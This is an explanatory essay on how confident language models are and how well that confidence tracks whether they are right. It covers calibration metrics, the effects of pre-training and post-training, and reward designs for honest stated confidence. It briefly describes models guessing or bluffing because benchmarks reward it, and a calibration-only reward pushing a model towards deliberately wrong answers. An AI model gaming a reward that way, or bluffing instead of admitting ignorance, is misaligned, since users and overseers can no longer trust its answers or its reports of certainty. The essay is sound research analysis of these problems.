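Reliable answers don't guarantee informative confidence, partly because they leave few errors to distinguish from correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about capital cities, gets 998 right and states 99.8% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Its AUROC would be higher if it gave lower confidence to its two mistakes, which might be about countries whose capital is not their best-known city. But getting the other 998 right doesn't make that likely, and an AUROC based on two errors is very unstable.

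When a model is almost always right, there is also little to gain from confidence that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Murphy's formula for the Brier score measures that separation as resolution, which can't exceed uncertainty, the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. That limit was 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, for Models A and B, which were right 80% of the time. At 99.8% accuracy it is 0.998 × 0.002, or about 0.002.

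Stating confidence also takes its own practice, separate from answering. Experienced physicians can diagnose well and still overestimate the chance of disease, and a model can likewise answer well but misjudge its confidence. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B answered more accurately when questions had more right answers, but its confidence fell under most methods of measuring it. Some methods measure confidence by how often repeated answers agree. A model asked to name a neighbour of France may say Spain one time and Italy the next, which lowers its measured confidence even though both answers are right.

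Kahneman and Klein don't infer that people's confidence is reliable when the conditions for expert intuition are met. They advise looking past the judge's confidence, so a user who follows their advice can trust a model on well-known capitals whatever confidence it states. Confidence may still often be reliable under these conditions, as it seems to be for weather forecasters and engineers, but that needs a separate test.

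A test that mixes subjects can make the step look better supported than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about capitals, all at 99% confidence, and gets 99 right, then makes 100 share forecasts, all at 50%, and gets 50 right. Its AUROC is 0.5 on each subject but 0.82 on the two together, because its confidence separates the easy subject from the hard one. That helps a user who doesn't know which subject is easier, but not one deciding which share forecast to believe.

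### Objections to the comparison

Experts learn from the consequences of their own decisions, but they also learn second-hand, as a model mostly does by reading about other people's decisions. Kahneman and Klein credit fire commanders with "both real and virtual experience", since they have imagined and talked about many more fires than they have fought. A written case can teach a model something similar if it includes the outcome.

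Written cases are a biased sample because doctors are more likely to write up a strange case than a routine one, so a model may misestimate how common each disease is. The physicians who got feedback only on the patients they chose to X-ray had a similar problem.

Developers can also train models on outcomes directly. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) cites Kahneman and Klein and describes a model built for immediate judgments. In the last stage of training, the model learned from the results of actions in simulated environments, under a proper scoring rule. Its accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from those environments rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. This shows that models lack feedback from outcomes only under some training methods. It doesn't show that a chatbot's stated confidence would improve with such training, because Bongard outputs probabilities directly and writes no text.

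Vandeventer and colleagues raise a different objection, that stated confidence "is generated text". In their view, a model learns how writers sound sure or unsure, but not whether those writers turn out to be right. This would explain why a model can sound sure for no good reason. But the answer "Paris" is also generated text, and it still carries information about France. Whether stated confidence is informative depends on which processes in the network produce it.

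Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for those processes in Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model. They found that the activations just after an answer influence the confidence the model then states. Replacing these activations with ones from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The activations also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Without written reasoning, the model's confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so it was informative but far from perfect.

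The objection is stronger for other models and other ways of asking. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model faced scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. It expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it chose a number. A difference this large suggests that habits of expression strongly affect the number.

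A model is easier to assess than an expert in one respect, because researchers can measure its internal signals but can't directly inspect an expert's hunch. These signals may distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when the model's stated confidence doesn't. But they also come from what the model has learned, so a myth it absorbed from thousands of pages may produce the same signals as knowledge.

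### Kind and wicked environments for models

Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) apply Hogarth's terms to language models in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*. They say that models do well in kind environments such as chess or cooking from a recipe, but "have no way to successfully navigate wicked learning environments". Their examples of wicked environments are entrepreneurship, healthcare diagnostics and customer engagement. A shop's chatbot, for instance, can find navy blue shirts, but if the customer leaves after seeing them, it can't tell whether the customer was dissatisfied, distracted or undecided.

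Wheeler and Jeunen, who work at the company aampe, argue that a model treats each conversation separately and doesn't update itself from what happens next, while retraining it on new data can damage what it learned before. They propose a separate program that learns from users' behaviour and passes its conclusions to the model.

The chatbot example is convincing, but the general claim is too strong. The claim combines two questions that Kahneman and Klein keep separate: whether the environment is regular and whether the learner gets good feedback. Wheeler and Jeunen call an environment wicked if its rules change, its feedback is poor or it keeps producing new situations. Hogarth's definition concerns only feedback. Better records may be enough to make an environment with stable rules and poor feedback learnable, but an environment with changing rules may be impossible to learn.

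Medical judgments differ in how quickly they get feedback. A laboratory can confirm a diagnosis the same day, but a prediction about a patient's health in ten years can't be checked until then. Wheeler and Jeunen therefore generalize too broadly when they class healthcare diagnostics as wicked, and so does *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) when it lists healthcare diagnosis among the fields where important tasks may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

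A model can learn in a different setting from the one where people use it. A hospital may never tell a model whether its diagnoses were right, but the model could have trained on thousands of cases with confirmed outcomes. Feedback quality matters while the model is learning. Poor feedback during use becomes a problem when conditions change and nobody notices that the old patterns no longer hold.

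Difficult environments don't rule out all skill either. The philosophy essay *Expertise* points out that some political forecasters do better than chance, although political events are largely unpredictable and forecasters get little feedback beyond whether the event occurred by the deadline. Even a model with no skill can be useful by stating 50%. Wheeler and Jeunen's claim holds in a narrower form, which is that a model can't learn from feedback it never receives, and misleading feedback can make it confident in its mistakes.

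### What the analogy predicts

The analogy is useful only if it helps to predict where a model's confidence will be informative. It leads to five predictions:

1. Immediate answers should be most accurate on subjects that are regular and that people describe often and correctly. They should get worse as a task moves from recognition to calculation.
2. Stated confidence should be most useful where a model gets a fair share of answers wrong and can recognise what distinguishes the questions it knows from the ones it doesn't. On very easy subjects, AUROC should vary erratically from test to test.
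3. On errors that many writers repeat, a model should be confidently wrong, and agreement among its repeated answers should be high as well.
4. On unpredictable events, a model may be well calibrated, but its confidence should do little to separate right forecasts from wrong ones.
5. Training that includes feedback on confidence should improve calibration more than training that only rewards right answers.

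If a model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones equally well on every subject, however regular or well documented, the second prediction would be wrong and the analogy would have little practical use.

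## How training shapes a model's confidence

Text prediction gives a language model feedback on its probabilities, while most post-training rewards good answers regardless of how sure the model was. A few recent methods also reward honest stated confidence. The difference between the stages is much like that between weather forecasters, who get feedback on their confidence as well as their forecasts, and physicians, who usually get it only on the diagnosis.

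### What text prediction rewards

During pre-training, the software scores each prediction by its log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Suppose "Paris" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "Lyon" the other 30%.

| Probability given to "Paris" | Loss if "Paris" follows | Loss if "Lyon" follows | Average loss |
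|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

The average loss is lowest when the probability the model gives "Paris" matches its true frequency. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily because it has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty for a single answer can't exceed 1.

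This feedback applies to individual tokens, however, while a user cares about what the whole answer means. It also does nothing to make the model's stated confidence honest, because the model learns to copy writers' claims of certainty whether or not the writers were right.

### Why calibration can carry over from tokens to meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest how training on tokens could also calibrate a model's semantic confidence. They treat the most common meaning among the sampled answers as the model's answer. The model is semantically calibrated if, for example, on questions where 70% of its samples agree on that answer, it is right 70% of the time.

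The argument starts with a miscalibrated model. When 70% of its samples agree on an answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would lower the model's loss, and applying it doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Whenever semantic confidence is 70%, the rule multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The top answer now gets 60%, and the average loss on these questions falls by about 0.023.

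Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule of this kind can lower its loss. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when such rules can lower its loss only slightly.

The next step is to assume that pre-training finds any improvement the model could easily learn, so a base model has no such gains left. Earlier work proved a weaker result of this type for neural networks. The assumption also fits how developers work, since they watch the loss on new text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care more about the number of errors and often keep training after the loss starts to rise, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

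A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely in all its wordings, it has to start adjusting at the first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". It therefore needs to estimate how likely it is to end up at Paris before it has written anything. The paper proves that a small extra computation could make the adjustment if the model had such estimates throughout its answer. This shows that a network can make the adjustment, but not that training will produce it, so the full argument remains a conjecture.

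Under the conjecture, a base model should be semantically calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts answering. Researchers can test for this condition, which a model can meet even when it can't answer correctly. A model can easily make this prediction for a question about the capital of France, but usually not for a long mathematics problem with worked steps, because the final answer depends on steps it has not yet written.

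Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition on five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained a small add-on for each model to predict the distribution of that model's own answers to school mathematics problems. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This check needs no answer key because it compares the add-on's predictions only with the model's own answers.

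The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training text. The paper names TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where calibration could fail. This fits the expectation that a model will be confidently wrong where many writers repeat the same error.

### What 650 evaluations found

The experiments covered models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained mathematics problems and two contained factual questions. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question. Each prompt contained five worked examples and called for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The combinations of model, dataset and answer style produced more than 650 evaluations.

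Base models that answered immediately were well calibrated in nearly every test. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration was also good when the models answered in full sentences, which can be worded in many ways.

The result also held for mathematics, where models generally do worse when they answer immediately than when they work through the problem first. A base model can therefore be poor at a kind of problem and still be calibrated on it, because its sampled answers disagree more when it is more likely to be wrong. This supports trusting intuitive confidence when a user measures it by asking the same question repeatedly, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not test stated confidence.

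Post-trained models were often overconfident. The clearest comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version further trained on example answers, and that second version after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The preference-trained version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, because training on example answers still uses log loss and preference training does not.

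Step-by-step reasoning made models poorly calibrated in mathematics. Base models became underconfident. Their most common final answer was almost always right on school problems, though often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

Whether this underconfidence is an error depends on what the confidence is meant to estimate. Suppose 30 of 50 worked solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, so semantic confidence is 60%. If the most common answer is right on nearly every such question, 60% is too low as an estimate of the chance that it is right. But 60% is the correct estimate of the chance that a user who asks only once will get a right answer. The overconfidence on competition problems is an error under either interpretation.

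### Why reasoning can improve stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached seemingly the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, with ordinary assistants from the same four model families. Each model worked through a question, reasoned about its confidence, and chose one of ten confidence bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

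An error may affect six of the comparisons in that count, because the paper's tables give identical figures for two different reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode. The pattern is still clear when those six are excluded.

Better answers do not explain the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right, compared with 64% for its ordinary counterpart. Yet its confidence was better calibrated (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246) and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.721 against 0.643).

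Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning mattered by removing parts of one model's chains of thought on trivia questions and having the model answer again from what was left.

| What the model had in front of it | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No discussion of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
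| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning at all | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The bottom row, where the model answered without reasoning, is the closest to intuitive confidence. The model was only slightly less accurate there, but its confidence was much less trustworthy by both measures.

Removing the alternatives from the model's reasoning made its calibration slightly worse than it was with no reasoning at all. The remaining reasoning supported only one answer, much like the consistent but weak evidence that makes people overconfident.

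Removing the hedging phrases raised AUROC but made calibration worse. The model became overconfident and gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. AUROC still rose because the 95% answers were generally right and the 65% answers generally wrong. Model B in the earlier worked example had the same strengths and faults.

Making the models reason longer by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve their calibration. Showing ordinary assistants three examples of reasoning that explored alternatives did help. On trivia questions, these examples cut the ordinary GLM-4 model's ECE from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796.

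These findings are compatible with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because the two papers measure different things. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question. Afterwards, it can use the solution it has just written to estimate whether its particular answer is right. If that solution is full of dead ends, 40% confidence may be justified even on a question the model usually gets right.

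Semantic confidence averages over many such solutions and ignores their contents. Reasoning can therefore make agreement among samples a poor guide to whether the most common answer is correct, while giving the model better grounds for its stated confidence in each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested reasoning only on mathematics, while the experiment with altered reasoning used factual questions. Neither study compared both kinds of confidence on the same models and problems.

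### Why rewarding good answers can harm confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plot the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before post-training but not afterwards. The graphs are now mainly of historical interest, and they show token probabilities, not stated confidence. But semantic confidence changed similarly in the experiments on Mistral 7B.

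Rewards can have this effect because a model scores highest by always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that one possible answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. Log loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But if training gives one point for a right answer, answering in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always giving the first answer scores 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the first answer every time. Its semantic confidence rises to 100%, although it is right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that reward training can put much of a model's probability on single outputs.

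Training on human feedback may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that this training rewards confident answers whether or not they are right, but does not measure the effect. The claim is plausible because readers' trust in an answer depends strongly on its wording and length, and raters who respond the same way would reward a model for sounding sure. A direct study of raters' choices would be stronger evidence.

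At least some of the damage can be repaired. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 for a preference-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Simple rescaling reduced it to 0.113, and further training to restore calibration reduced it to 0.024. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used base models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones. This lowered the error of another version of Llama 3.1 8B from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions. Using a small base model from Google, the same approach lowered the error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%.

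### Why tests encourage guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine the related problem of why models give a specific wrong answer when they could say "I don't know". They argue that base models would make some factual errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and invalid otherwise. If the model is roughly calibrated and there are many more possible false statements than true ones, the model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so the classifier can't recognise the ones it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only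 once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A calibrated model can still make things up. A base model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly.

Post-training could teach a model to hold back in such cases, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model knows 70 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 70 if it admits what it doesn't know and 73 on average if it guesses. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, guessing would average only 46. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, and they want the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely used benchmarks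 that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including tests of science, mathematics and coding.

In one example, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who asked more than once would have had reason to doubt the answers because they disagreed, but no single answer contained any sign that it might be wrong.

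Rewarding a model only for right answers encourages it to guess rather than decline to answer. The reward ignores the model's stated confidence, which therefore gets no feedback and can drift. Finlay and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with this kind of reward. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, which is no better than chance. The larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 83.3%, and its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.528.

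This doesn't always happen. Wang and colleagues gave similar training to Qwen3-8B, and its AUROC on mathematics benchmarks rose slightly, from 0.719 to 0.732. Its ECE stayed above 0.3.

### Rewards for honest confidence

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

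Reward = z − (c − z)²

As before, z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 0.6 earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, which averages 0.36. A model that states 1.0 earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, which averages 0.20.

If p is the true chance that an answer is right and c is the confidence the model states, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². The second term is zero when c equals p, leaving p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives that answer and states its true chance of being right.

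Both parts of the reward are necessary, as a comparison of three strategies for the same question shows.

| Strategy | Point for a right answer only | Brier penalty only | Both together | Point for a right answer, with log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, state 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Best answer, state 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 | Minus infinity |
| Deliberately wrong answer, state 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

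A model rewarded only with a point for each right answer gains nothing by reporting its confidence honestly. If the Brier penalty is the only training signal, the model's best strategy is to give wrong answers on purpose and report zero confidence in them. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports a related problem, in which training on calibration error alone drove a model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero but only 25% accuracy.

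The last column shows why log loss fails here, although it works well in pre-training. Its penalties have no upper limit, so they can outweigh the point for a right answer and make a deliberately wrong answer the best choice. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules can work if their penalties are bounded.

They tested the reward on a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions that normally require facts from two passages. In many cases they removed one or both of those passages, so the model had to detect when the evidence was incomplete. They also tested the model on six other datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and trivia.

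| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Feedback on confidence improved both calibration and discrimination, with almost no loss of accuracy. This supports the prediction that such feedback improves calibration more than rewarding correct answers alone. Those rewards lowered ECE on the training task, but mainly because accuracy rose closer to the model's high confidence. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose.

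Base models are usually calibrated in their semantic confidence, but the base model in the top row stated confidence that was far too high and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Pre-training seems to calibrate the probabilities of answers without teaching a model to put them into words.

Most of the improvement in calibration didn't depend on the model writing about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip its analysis of its own confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 for the model trained with ordinary rewards. Asking the model trained with ordinary rewards to analyse its confidence reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

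That last figure may be consistent with the success of reasoning models in stating their confidence, because the ordinary model had little room to explore alternatives. Even with this analysis, it wrote only 224 tokens per answer on average. Rewarding right answers may improve a model's stated confidence when it leads the model to weigh alternatives, even though the reward doesn't depend on the confidence it states.

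The stated confidence still missed some information. In a second experiment, on mathematics, a separate classifier that read the ordinary model's solutions reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the new reward. A short round of training on written analyses of uncertainty closed this gap but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

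### Why models keep stating the same few numbers

Wang and colleagues later found an obstacle to this kind of training. Before reward training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. A model can learn from rewards only for numbers that it tries. Wang and colleagues prove that the strength with which rewards make a number more or less likely is proportional to how often the model already states it, so a model that almost never says "30%" learns very slowly when to say it.

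When Qwen3-8B was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly moved its stated confidence among a few high values. The finished model did have a higher AUROC on mathematics benchmarks than the original (0.824 against 0.719), but its confidence still responded weakly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

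CalibSFT adds a stage before reward-based training in which the model practises stating a wider range of confidence levels. The original model first answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 30 times out of 50, its success rate is 60%, so its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. Training then uses every target value equally often, and the model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

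With this extra stage, ECE after reward training fell from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 in other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 in mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 in the other subjects.

Finlay and colleagues instead had models state their confidence twice, before and after reasoning. They scored the first estimate against the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second against whether the answer it had just given was right. On mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model's second estimate had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.092 and 0.753 using Damani and colleagues' reward in the same set-up. Accuracy was about 78% with both methods.

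Another method they compared is especially relevant to intuitive confidence because the model stated its confidence only before reasoning. The 30-billion-parameter model's stated confidence had an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall and gave nearly the same number every time, much like Model A in the earlier example. The smaller model reached an AUROC of 0.681 with the same method, so confidence before reasoning isn't always uninformative. The larger model's failure may come from its training. Finlay and colleagues found that rewards for the first number could be too weak to keep a model from giving only a few values, and they had to train that number separately for a while before adding the other rewards.

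*RL-ARC* (2026) extends these methods by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning. Developers can apply the same kind of reward to any task whose outcome eventually becomes known, including forecasting real events.

### How far calibration training carries over

Calibration training seems to transfer better for models than it did for the people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, but the gains usually shrink on new kinds of questions. Training with Damani and colleagues' reward gave an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and 0.21 on other datasets. Finlay and colleagues' method reduced their smaller model's ECE from 0.720 to 0.296 on hard factual questions, but the model, which got only 5% of them right, was still far too confident.

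Better calibration can also carry over to unfamiliar subjects without better discrimination. When Wang and colleagues used their preparatory stage without rewards, ECE outside mathematics fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model became less overconfident in those subjects but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, studied transfer in more detail with GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked a model each question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. They then calculated the model's accuracy at each level of agreement and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. In effect, they taught the model to report its semantic confidence, corrected for past errors, without answering repeatedly.

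This worked very well within familiar subjects. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. An ECE of 0.75 means that most of its answers were wrong, so the model was presumably answering at once instead of working the problems out. Training hardly changed its accuracy, so its intuitive answers remained poor, but its confidence became a useful guide to which were right.

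Steyvers and colleagues then trained the model on three subjects together and tested it on three new ones. Some versions learned only to rate their confidence in single answers. Others also learned to compare two questions and pick the one they were more likely to answer correctly.

| New subject | Before training: AUROC, ECE | After training on ratings: AUROC, ECE | After training on ratings and comparisons: AUROC, ECE |
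|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.76, 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.79, 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Discrimination improved in all three subjects, although the gain in law after training on ratings alone was not statistically significant. Calibration improved in medicine and law, but on misconceptions ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18, an increase that was also not statistically significant. A plausible reason for the increase is that the training taught the model how agreement among its answers relates to accuracy in ordinary subjects, whereas a widely repeated myth can produce strong agreement on a wrong answer.

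Transfer between the two ways of expressing confidence was much weaker. Training on comparisons alone did not improve AUROC for single answers in any of the new subjects. Training on ratings alone generally did not improve comparisons, though in medicine it helped the model pick the question it would answer correctly. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two as separate skills. The St. Louis forecasters showed a similar split between point and area forecasts.

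Training on both single answers and comparisons gave GPT-4.1 mini the best results for single answers, and it helped Llama on single answers too. But it made Llama no better at comparisons than training on comparisons alone, so training on both skills doesn't guarantee that each will improve the other.

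## Which subjects make stated confidence informative

A comparison of 33 models found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in professional subjects such as law and medicine, and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. This suggests that a regular environment is not enough to make a model's intuition trustworthy. Fixed rules determine every answer in mathematics and logic, so if regularity were enough, stated confidence should be most informative there.

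### A comparison of 33 models

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) sorted 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 subjects, into six groups of 250. Each model gave the letter of its answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt did not ask for reasoning, so the test comes close to measuring intuitive confidence, although some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason by default.

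| Group | Mean AUROC | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Only the top and bottom of this ranking are reliable. When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, the applied group came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each landed in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. After correction for the number of comparisons, the applied group was significantly ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other difference was significant.

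Accuracy does not explain the order. The models were least accurate on the applied group, at 82.8%, and most accurate on the humanities, at 92.2%. Across the six groups, accuracy and AUROC had a weak negative correlation (−0.31), and within individual models they had almost none (0.01).

This fits poorly with the simple form of the analogy with human experts, because arithmetic is about as regular as an environment can be, while law varies between countries and changes whenever a legislature amends it. A more careful prediction was that confidence would be most useful where a model gets a fair number of answers wrong and can recognise which questions it knows. The applied group fits that prediction, since it produced the most errors. But high error rates didn't generally go with high AUROCs, so differences in how well the model recognises what it knows would have to explain most of the variation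 in AUROC.

### Why rule-governed subjects may come last

Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific piece of knowledge. A model either has it or lacks it, and the difference may leave a clear trace. On a formal problem, a model can instead take several plausible steps and still reach a wrong answer. Cacioli offers this only as a hypothesis, because the study did not examine the models' activations.

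If calculation is the obstacle, working through a problem should improve a model's confidence more in mathematics than in factual recall. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models how likely they were to get a question right, both before and after they answered it.

| | Facts: AUROC before, after | Mathematics: AUROC before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.79 |
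| GPT-5.4 | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.72, 0.75 |
| Average of five open models | 0.61, 0.66 | 0.59, 0.62 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits the calculation account very well, because its confidence in mathematics was no better than chance beforehand and fairly informative afterwards. The other models don't fit it. GPT-5.4's confidence improved by similarly small amounts in mathematics and on facts, and the open models' confidence improved slightly more on facts than in mathematics.

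Cacioli found that GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.539 on formal reasoning and 0.777 on factual recall, but Kale found the opposite order for the same model. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Kale's mathematics questions ranged from school word problems to competition problems, so a model could get a good AUROC just by being less confident on the competition problems.

Calculation also can't fully explain why natural science ranks low. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) sorted trivia questions into six topics and measured how much information four models' confidence carried about whether their answers were right. For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology, although trivia mostly requires recall.

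A model's confidence can also be informative on problems it can't solve immediately. Base models are usually well calibrated on mathematics when researchers measure confidence by how much the models' immediate answers agree. Training also made GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on school mathematics much more informative while hardly changing its accuracy. So stated confidence is probably less informative in formal reasoning partly because of how models turn the available information into a number.

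A shortage of errors probably doesn't fully explain the weak results on formal questions. Strong models make few errors on these questions, which mainly makes their results noisy and doesn't obviously lower them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got only 8 of 250 wrong, and the 95% interval for its AUROC ran from 0.446 to 0.977. When Cacioli kept only the more precise results, the average for formal reasoning fell further, to 0.586, while the applied group stayed at 0.754. Some of that fall may come from dropping strong models, which often have more informative confidence. But GPT-5.4 made 41 errors in formal reasoning, more than in any other group, and its AUROC there was still close to chance.

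The mix of questions may matter more, because the applied group combines subjects as different as law, medicine and accounting. Part of its high AUROC may come from separating easier subjects from harder ones. Cacioli's results for single subjects are consistent with this, since most of the gap between applied and science subjects disappears, although formal subjects still rank lower. Among 47 subjects ranked by AUROC, the average rank was 19.6 for applied subjects, 21.1 for science and 28.8 for formal reasoning. The applied subjects did not rank significantly higher than the formal and science subjects combined (p = 0.18).

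### Limits of the ranking

The six groups are convenient labels and do not correspond to separate abilities. If they did, models with informative confidence in one formal subject would tend to have it in the others. Cacioli compared how informative models' confidence was across subjects and found an average correlation of 0.173 both between subjects in the same group and between subjects in different groups.

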